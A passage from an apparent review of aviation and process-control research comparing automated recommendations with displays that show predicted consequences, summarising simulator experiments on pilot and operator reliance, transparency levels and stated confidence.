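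*Investigating Flight Crew Recovery Capabilities from System Failures* (Mohrmann, Lemmers and Stoop, 2014), a Dutch study, shows how much the crew's own handling can matter. Ten crews of Airbus A330 pilots flew over the Atlantic in a simulator while fuel leaked at 1.5 kilograms a second. The automatic fuel management had failed, which made the leak difficult to recognise. All the crews had the same displays, so the study provides no direct evidence about the effect of a better one.

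The researchers stopped each session once the crew had settled on a diversion, then calculated how much fuel would remain on landing. The results ranged from 4,470 kilograms left for the best crew to a shortfall of about 500 kilograms for the worst, which would have run out. Crews lost between 41% and 94% of the fuel that could leak, and flew between 6% and 49% further than they needed to reach the nearest suitable airport.

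Some crews showed what Mohrmann and colleagues call "checklist bias". They assumed that the procedures would eventually make the situation clear and worked through them without asking whether they applied. Each procedure changed the configuration of the fuel system, which made the original fault harder to see. Crews who knew how the system worked, and where the procedures stopped being useful, tended to do better. The researchers classified the crews' behaviour before they looked at the fuel results, which guards against some bias. But with ten crews and 24 categories, some patterns will appear by chance.

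A consequence display for these crews could have shown the fuel expected on arrival at each airport, both if the leak continued and if it was stopped. It would have had to account for the leak's location, because only about half the fuel on board could reach the leak. A prediction that assumed all the fuel would drain away might have led a crew to choose a worse airport unnecessarily.

### A risk display for two damaged engines

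The European project Man4Gen (2012 to 2016) tried to build a display for situations like this. The project's summary, *Final report of research methods and results* (Rankin, Ekström and colleagues, 2015), reports that crews in its early simulator studies varied greatly in how they understood and handled unexpected events. The German Aerospace Center then developed a Risk Information System, which *Managing the Unexpected* (Buch, Niedermeier and Stepniczka, 2017) introduced as a new way of displaying failures.

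The system added pages in the style of the Airbus fault display. One page showed a risk rating for each coming phase of the flight. In a published example, landing and going around (breaking off a landing to try again) carried the most risk, because the aircraft would climb slowly and might swing from side to side. Another page showed ratings for the effect of the failures on control, performance, automation and endurance. Pilots could open further pages with causes and points to consider, which the designers worded so that they would not sound like orders.

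These pages showed consequences further ahead than NASA's did. A reduced climb rate is an effect of the failure, but a warning about it under "go-around" tells the crew what will happen if they go around. However, the designers had drawn the pages in advance, and the simulator displayed them at set times or after particular events. The experiment therefore tested how crews used such predictions, not whether an onboard computer could produce them.

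Mohrmann and Field (2017) report results for 14 crews in *Training Sensemaking for the Modern Flight Deck*. Three crews had neither the display nor special training, seven had only training in a strategy for handling confusing situations, and four had both the training and the display.

The scenario closely resembled the island case. The oil in the right engine overheated, and if the crew kept climbing at full thrust, they received an instruction from the aircraft to shut that engine down. Lightning then damaged the controls of the left engine, leaving it with only two settings, near-maximum thrust and idle. Meanwhile, thunderstorms were closing in on the airport the crew had just left. The standard response was to shut down the hot engine, but that would leave the crew with only an engine they could barely regulate. The researchers gave credit to crews who kept the hot engine running within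 its limits, or restarted it, even though this went against the procedure.

The researchers scored each crew on 30 desirable decisions and actions and found no clear difference between the groups. The averages below come from their scores for the individual crews.

| Average score | No training or display (3 crews) | Training only (7 crews) | Training and display (4 crews) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 items | 64% | 65% | 74% |
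| Overheating right engine | 45% | 53% | 55% |
| Damaged left engine | 67% | 67% | 89% |
| Route and weather | 75% | 70% | 91% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 58% |

The crews with the display did better overall by about three items out of 30. This is some evidence that the display helped, but there are several other possible explanations. One crew that had only the training scored 14% on the left engine, and leaving it out would raise that group's average from 67% to 76%. The display existed only in the A320 simulator in Braunschweig, while the crew numbers suggest that all the crews with only the training flew the A330 simulator in Amsterdam. The lead author scored the crews from recordings that included their displays, so could presumably tell which group each crew was in, although an experienced instructor checked the scores.

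The display may have changed how the crews spent their time. The researchers logged each crew's activities and first counted the full duration of each one, even when activities overlapped. By that measure, the median crew with the display spent about 20 minutes longer carrying out appropriate actions and 19 minutes longer on long-term planning than the median crew with training alone. These differences disappeared when the researchers divided the time between overlapping activities. The crews with the display may have been doing more tasks at once without giving any more attention to planning.

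The display made almost no difference to how crews handled the overheating engine, the part of the scenario most like the decision about A. This may be because the pages lacked a prediction about the shutdown itself. The published examples could show that an engine had become less reliable or that landing had become riskier, but none showed what shutting down the engine would do. A crew about to follow the shutdown instruction needed to read that they would be left with one engine and two thrust settings.

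## Experiments comparing recommendations with information about outcomes

Several experiments have compared instructions and recommendations with displays that leave the choice open. None gave one group of participants a recommendation alone and another group the same recommendation with its consequences, so the exact content of each display matters.

### When the advice is wrong

Ice can make an aircraft stall in two ways that call for opposite responses. If ice disrupts the airflow over the wing, the pilot should lower the nose. If it disrupts the airflow over the tailplane, the nose drops by itself, and the pilot usually has to pull back and raise the flaps. A pilot who mistakes one for the other will make the stall worse.

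Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, compared two kinds of display for helping pilots handle icing. A status display shows the condition of the system, in this case the location of the ice, while a command display recommends an action. They divided 27 pilots into three groups of nine. One group had a status display, one had a command display and one had no aid. Each pilot flew 20 simulated approaches, eight with ice on the wing, eight with ice on the tailplane and four with no ice. The aid was right 70% of the time, according to Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), who describe the experiment as part of a larger project on icing.

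Neither display showed consequences. A pilot who knew how each kind of stall develops could infer them from the status display, but the command display didn't show where the ice was.

Pilots with either display handled the ice better than unaided pilots when the information was accurate, and worse when it was inaccurate. Inaccurate information did more harm when it came as a command, and when the pilots were unfamiliar with that kind of icing. The simulator also reproduced the shaking that each kind of icing causes in the airframe or the controls, so a pilot who read "tailplane" and still had to choose a response could have noticed that the shaking didn't fit. A pilot told to "pull back" could obey without thinking about where the ice was, which is one likely reason wrong commands did more harm.

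An aid that is right 70% of the time gives pilots seven good recommendations for every three bad ones, so it helps overall only if a bad recommendation does less than 7/3 (about 2.3) times as much harm as a good one does good. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be the better choice unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues made an exception for urgent problems such as a stall, where a fast response may be worth the risk of a wrong one. They preferred a status display when the pilot has more time or a wrong action would be very harmful. Both conditions hold on the island, where the operator has 40 minutes and may be about to stop an engine that cannot restart.

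The gap was larger in a helicopter experiment in Delft. Friesen, Borst and colleagues (2022), in *Human-automation interaction for helicopter flight*, asked eight pilots in a simulator to fly between targets with little reserve fuel while avoiding circular areas of bad weather. Each pilot used three displays, including a constraint display, which shows operators the limits on what they can do and leaves the choice to them.

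| Display | What it added to the map | Consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Direct distance to each target | Absent; pilots had to estimate the length of a detour |
| Advisory | One recommended route and the extra distance it required | Shown for the recommended route only |
| Constraint | All the safe turning points, with rings marking 1, 2, 3 and 4 km of extra distance | Shown for every safe route with one turn |

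The researchers built two situations to exploit limits in the software behind the advisory and constraint displays. In one, the shortest route ran through a gap between two areas of bad weather and needed two turns, but the software considered only routes with a single turn. In the other, a new area of bad weather appeared on the map, but the software ignored it, so the recommended route went straight through it.

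| Pilots who chose the best route | Baseline | Advisory | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between two weather areas | 8 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| New weather area | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Both situations | 14 of 16 | 6 of 16 | 14 of 16 |

The pilots who used the advisory display did worse, even though it contained everything on the baseline display and more. The difference is statistically significant in the gap situation, but the difference with the new weather is not significant once the researchers correct for the number of tests.

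No pilot followed the advice into bad weather. They could see that the recommended route crossed the new area, and they went around it, but half chose the longer way, on the side the recommended route had favoured. Friesen and colleagues suspect that the pilots still used the wrong route as a starting point. An island operator who rejects "shut down A" might similarly make only a small change to the advice, such as shutting A down ten minutes later, and never consider running it at reduced load.

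These results come only from situations where the advice was wrong or second-best. Suppose pilots with the advisory display always choose the best route when the advice is right, and pilots with the baseline display choose the best route 14 times in 16 in every situation. The advisory display then produces more good choices overall if its advice is wrong less than 20% of the time. Pilots with the baseline display probably do better than 14 in 16 on ordinary routes, in which case the advice would have to be wrong even less often.

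### Showing every option

The constraint display showed the consequences of many routes, but pilots chose no better with it than with the plain map. This is weak evidence against showing consequences, because pilots made only two poor choices with the plain map, which left little room for improvement. The constraint display was also flawed, since it left out routes with two turns and its safe area was wrong once the new weather appeared. Pilots said it was hard to learn and took a lot of work to use properly. Some tried turning points on both sides of an obstacle before choosing, while others never set a turning point.

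A map of obstacles also makes the consequences fairly easy to see. A pilot can compare two detours by eye, so a ring marking 2 km adds little. An operator on the island can't see from a hot bearing or an empty air tank that a six-hour power cut may follow, so a prediction could add much more there.

The pilots' fuel predictions are a better test, because fuel is harder to judge by eye. Before each leg, pilots predicted whether they had enough fuel to reach the next target, and before the first two legs they also made a prediction for the rest of the course. Friesen and colleagues analysed these predictions for seven of the eight pilots. On the course with the gap, pilots using the advisory display made 14 predictions about the rest of the course and never overestimated how far they could get, whereas they overestimated four times with the baseline display and five times with the constraint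 display.

This probably happened because only the advisory display gave the extra distance for every leg. The constraint display gave detailed distances for the current leg but only a single outer limit for each later one. The specific prediction therefore seems to have helped pilots foresee whether they would run short, even though the recommendation beside it led most of them away from the best route.

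When the new weather appeared, both the route and the predicted distance were wrong. Three of the seven pilots with the advisory display then wrongly expected to complete the leg, compared with one with the constraint display and none with the baseline. All three had chosen the longer way round. With so few pilots, this difference could be due to chance, but we would expect it if a recommendation and its predicted consequence came from the same faulty calculation, because the operator could not then use one to check the other.

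In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) instead showed all their pilots some consequences of every option and gave only some of them recommendations as well. The 32 professional pilots had to choose an airport after something had gone wrong in flight. Each used one of four versions of a decision-support system on a tablet. Every version had a table of nearby airports with the time needed to reach each one, the fuel remaining on arrival, and details of the runway and weather.

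The baseline version had only the table and a map. A second version recommended up to three airports and marked possible problems in yellow and red. A third, called continuous support, had the coloured warnings but no recommendations, and was available throughout the flight. The fourth combined continuous support with recommendations in an emergency.

In one scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg airport an hour before the pilots were due to land. The system recommended Hanover, the usual alternative, but did not account for the many other Hamburg-bound aircraft that would also go there. The researchers had told the pilots that the system used only the information in the table, and counted it as over-reliance when a pilot chose Hanover without considering traffic.

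| Version | Pilots who over-relied |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 |
| Both | 3 of 8 |

Pilots were more likely to overlook the traffic when they had recommendations than when they had only the table (p = 0.02). That result narrowly misses the usual significance threshold if we correct for the three comparisons Zhang and colleagues made with the baseline, but the difference is large and the pilots' behaviour supports it. Only two pilots in the recommendation group thought of the traffic, and both were among the three who had set the recommendations aside and looked for options themselves.

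There is much less evidence that continuous support is safer than recommendations. The two groups differed by only two pilots, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 60% of the time if the versions had the same effect. One reason may be that the coloured warnings worked partly as advice. The system marked slightly wet runways at Berlin and several other airports in red. Pilots judged the runways usable, but many found the red hard to ignore, and one said it was why he had looked at Hanover. The baseline display showed the same runway information without the colour, and pilots hardly commented on it. A designer who colours "no restart for six hours" red but leaves "bearing seizes in 40 minutes" black could influence an operator in the same way.

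The Hamburg scenario also shows the danger of an incomplete list. The table gave fuel, time and weather for every airport but left out the traffic that made Hanover a poor choice. Seven of the eight baseline pilots chose Berlin, and five of them gave traffic in Hanover as a reason, so experts can account for a consequence that the table omits. They seem less likely to do so once the system has recommended an airport.

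### Information that arrives before it is needed

With continuous support, pilots could also look at the table during normal flight and decide where they would go if something went wrong. This helped most when a passenger had a heart attack over open sea on the way from Tenerife to Munich. Nearly all the pilots in every group chose Casablanca, but those with both continuous support and recommendations decided about 82 seconds sooner on average than those with recommendations alone (p = 0.073). Many in the faster group had already picked Casablanca for an urgent emergency, and the recommendation confirmed their choice. Pilots without that preparation had to check the recommendation first.

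In an earlier scenario with an engine failure, pilots using any of the other three versions decided sooner than the baseline group, by an average of 85 seconds with recommendations, 99 with continuous support and 119 with both. But timing started when pilots opened the system or switched it to emergency mode, and by then those with continuous support had already done some of their thinking while studying the airports. Thinking ahead is a real benefit in an emergency, but the shorter times do not mean that the display made pilots think faster.

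Early preparation helped less when events did not go as planned. Pilots took several minutes to deal with the engine failure, and by then the aircraft had moved. In the Hamburg scenario, they had prepared to land quickly but instead needed a convenient airport near their destination. No version made them significantly faster. For the island, this suggests showing the consequence of losing the starting air as soon as the leak appears, before the bearing alarm sounds. The operator could then decide in advance which engines must keep running, but the display would have to update the prediction when the bearing started to heat up.

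In *A Pilot Study*, Arnold, Robertson and colleagues (2025) tested LISA, an assistant that gives pilots short spoken and written warnings without being asked. It bases them on a comparison of the aircraft's state with records of past accidents and near-accidents. The control group could question a chatbot, the language model Claude 3 Opus, which had access to aircraft manuals and other flying material. The 23 volunteers flew a simulated small aircraft from Telluride, a mountain airport in Colorado. The aircraft was fully loaded and the air was 39 °C, a combination that greatly reduces performance.

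In the first scenario, the engine had lost some of its power before take-off. The only sign was a gauge reading about 2,500 revolutions per minute instead of at least 2,650, and the right response was to abandon the take-off. All the pilots with the chatbot took off and crashed, while 80% of those with LISA avoided the accident. In the second scenario, the engine was healthy, but the wind favoured a runway that led uphill towards a closed canyon. All the pilots with LISA climbed to a safe height, compared with 4 of the 11 with the chatbot. (These results leave out any pilots who refused to fly, although refusing was a safe choice.)

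The differences are too large to be due to chance, but they have several possible causes. LISA and the chatbot differed in what information they gave, when they gave it and whether the pilot had to ask for it. A pilot who has not noticed the low engine speed will not ask about it. In the second scenario, nine of the eleven control pilots did not use the chatbot, so the comparison was mainly between LISA and no help. The other two received wrong advice about the flaps, which reduced the aircraft's performance, and both crashed. Newer language models are more capable than Claude 3 Opus and might answer the flap question correctly, but a chatbot that waits for questions would still not have alerted pilots to the low engine speed.

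LISA's messages included little about consequences. In the flight that Arnold and colleagues illustrate, LISA warned of the runway's dangers, then reminded the pilot to set the propeller and flaps, gave a climb speed and prompted the pilot to raise the wheels. The first message at least implied a consequence, while the others were mostly instructions. The experiment is therefore good evidence for giving pilots a correct and timely warning, whether or not it includes a prediction.

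The experiment also favoured LISA, because LISA works by comparing flights with past accidents and the scenarios closely followed real ones. Both scenarios contained a serious danger, so the experiment could not measure how often LISA would interrupt a safe flight or how pilots would respond after a week of unnecessary warnings.

### Aids that calculate consequences without showing them

A system can use consequences to choose its advice without telling the operator what they are, as Vista mostly did in mission control. Researchers in Italy and Ireland tested a modern example on a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, explain how it values actions. It uses an influence diagram, a Bayesian network with the operator's possible decisions and the value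 of their outcomes added. Like Vista, it ranks actions by expected utility, which for an action a is

EU(a) = Σ U(a, h) × P(h | e),

where U(a, h) is the utility of the action if the plant is in state h, and P(h | e) is the probability of that state given the instrument readings e.

In the island example with the uncertain sensor and empty tanks, such a program would recommend waiting for the inspection. An operator who saw only "wait for inspection" would not learn that the recommendation depended on the tanks being empty, or how bad the alternative was.

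The formaldehyde aid also repeats its network over a limited number of future time steps, so it can represent processes such as a tank losing pressure while a backup supply starts up. When the operator has to set a valve by hand, a second program, trained by trial and error in a simulation, suggests an exact value. As a safeguard, the aid shows this value only if it falls inside the range the influence diagram supports. Otherwise it shows only the range.

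Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) compared four kinds of support, including the aid, in another paper called *Managing the unexpected*, which is unrelated to the German risk display. They recruited 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, and analysed results from 87.

| Group | Alarms | Procedures | AI aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All shown | On paper | No |
| 2 | Prioritised | On paper | No |
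| 3 | Prioritised | On screen | No |
| 4 | Prioritised | On screen | Yes |

Participants in group 4 saw the potential consequences of the fault and a shortened procedure adapted to the state of the plant. The published descriptions do not mention predictions for the recommended action or for any alternative. With similar information, the operator on the island would know that the bearing may seize and how to stop A, but not that A would then be unable to restart.

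All participants faced three scenarios. In the first, the automatic pressure control on the methanol tank failed. In the second, the tank lost its main supply of nitrogen and the backup was slow to start. In the third and hardest, a cooling fault threatened to overheat the reactor and set off a flood of alarms. Participants could not repair this fault from the control room, so they had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes while a colleague in the plant dealt with it.

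In the first two scenarios, group 4 acted sooner than group 3 and restored the tank pressure sooner. In the second, they also kept the tank in a safer condition. But the aid had no detectable effect on the share of participants who failed in any of the three scenarios. The researchers graded "overall performance" in the first two scenarios by how quickly people recovered, so group 4's higher grades mostly reflect the same gain in speed.

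The aid also detected faults before the ordinary alarm did, so the gain in speed may have come from group 4's head start rather than from the consequences or the advice. Separating these effects would have required one group that received only the early detection and another that was also shown the consequences of the fault but given no procedure.

In the reactor scenario, group 4 acknowledged more alarms than group 3, but the tests detected no other difference between them. Failures fell detectably at only one step, from group 1 to group 2, where the researchers prioritised the alarms and left the procedures on paper (p = 0.034). This result is tentative because it came from one of 31 tests comparing those two groups, and one or two of those tests would be significant by chance if nothing had changed. Still, it makes sense that a person facing dozens of alarms would benefit more from seeing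 fewer of them than from an added explanation of the fault, which is more to read.

Abbas and colleagues reported on 47 people, some with the same aid and some without, who were probably the same people as in groups 3 and 4. They averaged the three scenarios and again found that people with the aid responded faster but recovered the plant about equally well. They did not report significance tests for this comparison. Their result for overall performance is also hard to interpret, because they give the unaided group the better score but define that score by recovery time, on which the aided group did better.

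Eye-tracking showed that people with the aid looked mainly at its suggestions and less at the full procedures, though a few checked the suggestions against the procedures. People who set the controls further from the suggested values took longer to recover the plant. The suggestions may have been good, or more capable participants may have both followed them more precisely and recovered the plant faster.

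### Predicting where the plant is heading

Engineers at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government centre for nuclear research, designed a system to help operators choose actions that suit both the plant's present state and the condition it is moving towards. Thomas, Boring and colleagues (2013) describe it in *A Computerized Operator Support System Prototype*. The prototype combined an alarm system, diagrams of the pipework, computerised procedures and a module that recommended actions.

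The engineers demonstrated it in a simulated control room with a leak of reactor coolant outside the containment building. If operators did not isolate the leak very quickly, they would have to shut the reactor down, which is costly. Prediction suits this scenario because operators need to know whether they have enough time. But the first version used stand-ins for the modules that would check the sensors and diagnose the fault. The demonstration also had no comparison group, so it provides no evidence that prediction improves decisions.

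In *Predictive Displays for a Process-Control Schematic Interface* (2015), Yin, Wickens and colleagues report a controlled test of prediction on a simpler task. Fifty people with no professional experience ran a simulated mixing process. One group had no predictor, and four groups had predictors that showed how the process was changing, each with a different degree of precision. More precise predictors generally helped more, and the two coarsest were clearly inferior, but intermediate precision gave the best overall results.

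A predictor of this kind shows what will happen if the operator does nothing, but it does not compare possible actions in advance. Someone running a mixer can make a small adjustment, watch the prediction change and adjust again. Engine A cannot be partly shut down, so the computer would have to simulate the shutdown before the operator commits to it. The finding about precision may still apply, since the island's operator needs to know whether a restart takes ten minutes or six hours but gains little from a forecast precise to the second.

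### What pilots preferred

In the helicopter experiment, pilots rated the advisory display highest, although they made their worst choices with it. Friesen and colleagues measured preference by asking pilots how confident they felt using each display. The ratings did not differ significantly on ordinary routes. When new weather appeared, ratings for the plain map tended to fall, while those for the advisory display stayed high, even though pilots could see that its advice was wrong.

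The pilots may have been rating convenience. Flying a helicopter by hand takes constant attention, and a suggested route saves planning even if the pilot has to alter it. They may also not have known what they had missed. Some realised during the flight that they should have gone the other way, but most did not seem to know they had chosen a longer route. The problem did not show up in the pilots' ratings of their own situation awareness, because people cannot report a better option they never noticed.

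The pilots also rated both aids as more helpful than the plain map for planning a route and estimating fuel, although the constraint display did not improve their choice of routes. There was a similar gap between self-rated performance and accuracy in the University of York experiment.

The diversion pilots were more divided about recommendations. Zhang and colleagues report that 17 of the 32 found them helpful or wanted them, while 11 rejected them or found them unhelpful, often because they felt the system was taking over the decision. All the pilots accepted the coloured warnings, which seemed less forceful. But half of the pilots who saw the warnings without recommendations overlooked the traffic at Hanover, so they may have underestimated how much a red cell could influence them.

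Thirty of the 32 pilots most valued having so much information in one place, which the baseline version already provided. More than half also asked what the system's figures took into account, such as whether the fuel shown at an airport included the final reserve and whether the stopping distance allowed for the failure they had just experienced. Few asked how the AI worked. Even a correct prediction of a consequence can mislead a pilot who makes the wrong assumption about what it covers.

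Ratings matched performance much better at Telluride. Pilots rated LISA far more helpful than the chatbot, and Arnold and colleagues found that opinions generally followed how well the pilots had done. One pilot, however, ignored LISA's advice, then blamed it for failing to prevent the accident and gave it the lowest score. Some who gave the chatbot a middling score said they had hardly used it or did not want to offend the researchers.

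The difference between Telluride and Delft may lie in what the pilots could see. Pilots know a flight went badly if they hit the ground, but they may never find out that a safe route was two kilometres too long. Most poor decisions in a control room are probably closer to the overlong route, because the plant survives and nobody learns how the other choice would have turned out. Researchers could show operators their results, including the better options they missed, before asking which display they would want to use.

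## Experiments on transparency, confidence and reliance

Most of the experiments so far used complicated simulations, with displays that differed in several ways at once. Other researchers have used a much simpler task, in which people choose between two uncrewed vehicles with advice from a computer. The researchers vary the information shown beside the advice, including the predicted outcome of sending each vehicle. The participants are mostly students, but they make enough decisions for the researchers to measure how often they accept correct advice and reject wrong advice.

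### Three levels of transparency

Much of this research follows a model from the US Army Research Laboratory, which Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) set out in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*. The model divides what a system can show into three levels. Level 1 is what the system is doing, including its current state, its goal and the action it proposes. Level 2 is its reasoning and the constraints it considered. Level 3 is what it expects to happen, including predicted consequences, the chance of success and the uncertainty in both. On the island, "shut down A" belongs to level 1, the 95 °C limit to level 2 and "no restart for about six hours" to level 3.

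Level 3 is the closest laboratory counterpart to consequence disclosure, but a display can reach it by predicting only the outcome of the proposed action, without showing what would happen if the operator did nothing or whether the operator could reverse the action. Level 3 also includes the system's reliability, so a screen that showed only "80% likely to succeed" would qualify, even though it would not show the operator what would happen if the action failed.

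Chen and colleagues thought that some displays do not need all three levels. They suggested that when time is short, an operator may need only the proposed action and its predicted outcome. They expected extra information to add to the operator's workload, though less if the computer worked out the predictions. They did not expect transparency always to raise trust, because a display that shows a system is unreliable should lower it.

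### Choosing between two vehicles

In an early test of the model, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, asked people to send air, land and sea vehicles on missions. Stowers and colleagues (2020) ran a similar experiment. In both, a computer proposed plans for defending a base, and participants chose the best one. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) review both experiments in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* and report that participants judged the plans more accurately when they had more information, with no increase in workload. Response times increased in one experiment and did not change in the other.

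Both experiments used cumulative displays, so people who saw predicted outcomes also saw the reasoning, and neither experiment tested predictions alone. The fullest displays also included uncertainties, such as how fog might affect a vehicle's speed. Such warnings could improve people's choices without any prediction, by showing them what to check. A related evaluation, *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), found that performance rose as a similar interface showed more information, although people seemed to find it less usable once it displayed uncertainty.

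Researchers in Australia have since run a series of larger experiments. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) had 131 students complete 200 missions each. In each mission, the students had up to 25 seconds to choose between two vehicles based on arrival time, fuel use and how easily an enemy could spot each one. The importance of each factor varied between missions, and conditions such as rain changed some of the figures. The system recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time.

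With the plain display, the students had to adjust the figures themselves. The fuller display showed the adjusted figures for both vehicles, the amount the system had added or subtracted for each condition, and which vehicle was better on each factor. It therefore showed the predicted consequences of both options, but also the system's reasoning. Each student used both displays, in varying order.

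| | Plain display | Fuller display |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 s | 10.7 s |
| Workload (1–10) | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Trust (1–5) | 2.4 | 2.6 |

All these differences are statistically significant except the one for wrong advice. Correct decisions rose from about 82.5% to 86.5%. In practice missions without advice, the students had chosen correctly 83% of the time, so advice on the plain display seems to have made them faster but no more accurate.

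Surprisingly, the fuller display did not help students reject wrong advice, even though it contained evidence of the system's errors. The system gave wrong advice when it overlooked a condition or miscalculated its effect. A student could have compared the bars with the map and noticed, for example, that the system had left out the rain.

Signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two things apart from a general readiness to say yes, helps to explain the result. If H is the share of right advice that people accept and F is the share of wrong advice that they accept, then

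d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. A higher d′ means that people are better at telling right advice from wrong, and a lower c means that they are readier to agree. With the fuller display, d′ rose from 1.81 to 2.15 and c fell from −0.25 to −0.39.

These two changes almost cancelled out for wrong advice. The average rates in the table suggest that if the students had become better at telling right advice from wrong but no readier to agree, they would have accepted about 89% of the right advice and rejected 77% of the wrong. They would have made slightly fewer correct decisions overall (about 86%), because most of the advice was right. Agreeing more often was therefore sensible when every mistake was equally serious. It would be the wrong choice on the island if wrongly accepting a shutdown did much more harm than wrongly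 rejecting one.

### A prediction with and without its working

Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, came closer to testing the levels separately. They gave 142 students 120 missions each, half with a recommendation and half without. The recommendations were right 82.5% of the time. One group had no extra information. Another saw each vehicle's final figures, adjusted by the system for the conditions, and a visual cue to which factors mattered most. The third group also saw how the system had worked out the figures.

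The researchers classed the final figures as level 2 and the version with the working as level 3. The final figures already show the predicted result of the student sending each vehicle, and the working shows where that prediction came from, so comparing the two does not test the effect of disclosing consequences.

| | No extra information | Final figures | Figures with working |
|---|---|---|---|
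| Time for a correct decision | 14.2 s | 19.9 s | 15.7 s |
| Workload (0–100) | 51.3 | 59.3 | 52.9 |
| Trust (1–5) | Not compared | 2.1 | 2.6 |

Among students given a recommendation, those with either kind of extra information chose correctly 91% of the time, significantly more often than those with none. Without a recommendation, the extra information made no detectable difference. A direct test found no significant difference between these two effects, so the experiment does not show that predictions help only alongside a recommendation. Adding the working did not detectably improve accuracy, with or without a recommendation.

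Showing the working saved time compared with showing only the final figures. Students who had extra information had to report after each mission whether it was accurate. Those who saw only the final figures had to redo the sums to check them, while those who saw the working could look for a missing or incorrect item. The group with no extra information had nothing to check, which may be partly why it was fastest.

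An operator on the island would face the same problem if the screen showed only the prediction "no restart for six hours". If it split this into four hours to repair the leak and two to refill the tanks, an operator who knew a fitter was already at the leak could correct the estimate. A prediction may therefore need to come with some of its reasons to be useful, although this makes the effect of the prediction alone harder to measure.

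### The pattern across experiments

The Australian results are fairly consistent. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, an earlier experiment from the same research group, a fuller display raised acceptance of right advice from 88% to 94% but had no overall effect on how often people rejected wrong advice. Among people with the fuller display, those using the more reliable system rejected less of its wrong advice than those using the less reliable one, perhaps because they had stopped checking a system that was usually right.

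*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) reports two more experiments, with 73 and 88 students and advice that was correct 80% of the time. Students again accepted more correct advice with the fuller display, but did not reject more wrong advice. The researchers then combined six of the group's experiments. On average, the fuller display made people faster, lowered their workload, raised their trust and helped them tell correct advice from wrong. They got better at telling the two apart by accepting more correct advice, and they also became more inclined to agree with the advice.

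In part of each experiment, students could choose whether to see the fuller display. They chose it for only 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, although it was free. In the first experiment, they chose it more often for missions they considered difficult, but not detectably more often when a mistake would cost them more of their bonus. If the island's screen kept its predictions behind a button, operators might not press it when the stakes were highest.

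Results elsewhere are more mixed. Tatasciore and colleagues note that Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) found that more transparency made people worse at rejecting wrong advice and at telling it from right advice. By contrast, van de Merwe and colleagues found improvements in both accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice in three of the experiments they reviewed.

Their review covers 17 experiments, 12 of which used participants without expertise in the task. All 17 compared lower and higher levels of transparency, with each level adding information to the one before. None tested showing a proposed action and its predicted outcome without the reasoning, the combination Chen and colleagues suggested for urgent decisions.

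One experiment in the review did add an outcome to the message. A robot reported what it had seen and which way it was turning, and also told some participants that the turn was to avoid a collision. This did not improve their awareness of the situation. But like "shut down A to save the bearing", the added information covered only the harm the action would prevent.

The review also includes three experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson (2021) with licensed nuclear operators. In the first two, operators responded faster, reported less workload and detected more problems when information about automatic equipment appeared beside that equipment on the control-room displays or in spoken messages. In the third, operators detected fewer problems and checked less when separate screens described the activities of a system that ran the whole plant. The information described what the automation was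 doing, not the consequences of the operators' choices, but the results suggest that a prediction on a separate screen could distract operators from the plant.

A meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) found a large average benefit of transparency for accuracy and a medium one for speed, according to *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025). Transparency also made people depend more on automation. The meta-analysis counted several kinds of information as transparency, including raw data, the system's stated confidence and instructions about how it worked, so its averages do not measure the effect of showing predicted outcomes.

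### When the system states its confidence

A system's stated confidence is its estimate of how likely its advice is to be right. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this separately from transparency in their 2024 experiment. For 67 of the 131 students, each recommendation included a statement that the system was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which the researchers explained as 90% and 60% confident. The advice was right at exactly those rates.

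The labels had no detectable overall effect on accuracy, speed, workload or trust with either display. They changed how readily students agreed with the system, but did not make students better at telling right advice from wrong. When the system was highly confident, students accepted 91% of its right advice and rejected 64% of its wrong advice. When it was somewhat confident, they accepted 87% of the right advice and rejected 74% of the wrong advice.

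Participants could have used the confidence labels better, at least with the plain display. They made about 83 correct decisions per 100 missions with that display. If they had accepted every highly confident recommendation and otherwise decided for themselves, with the 82% accuracy they had achieved in practice, they would have made about 86 (45 of the 50 with highly confident advice and about 41 of the other 50).

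The usefulness of a confidence label also depends on how much the accuracy of the advice varies. Tatasciore and colleagues compare their result with an experiment on aircraft icing by McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in which confidence information made pilots less likely to follow wrong advice. In that experiment, high-confidence advice was right 89% of the time and low-confidence advice only 25% of the time. A pilot who rejected all the low-confidence advice would therefore usually have been right, whereas rejecting advice that is right 60% of the time would usually be a mistake.

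Stated confidence cannot replace information about consequences. In the island example with the uncertain sensor, a 60% chance of a real fault justified an immediate shutdown with full tanks but not with empty ones.

### Trust and self-confidence

People also differ in how confident they are in their own ability. One hypothesis is that they rely on a system when their trust in it exceeds this confidence, and otherwise do the task themselves. If this is right, a display could increase reliance either by making the system seem better or by making people doubt themselves.

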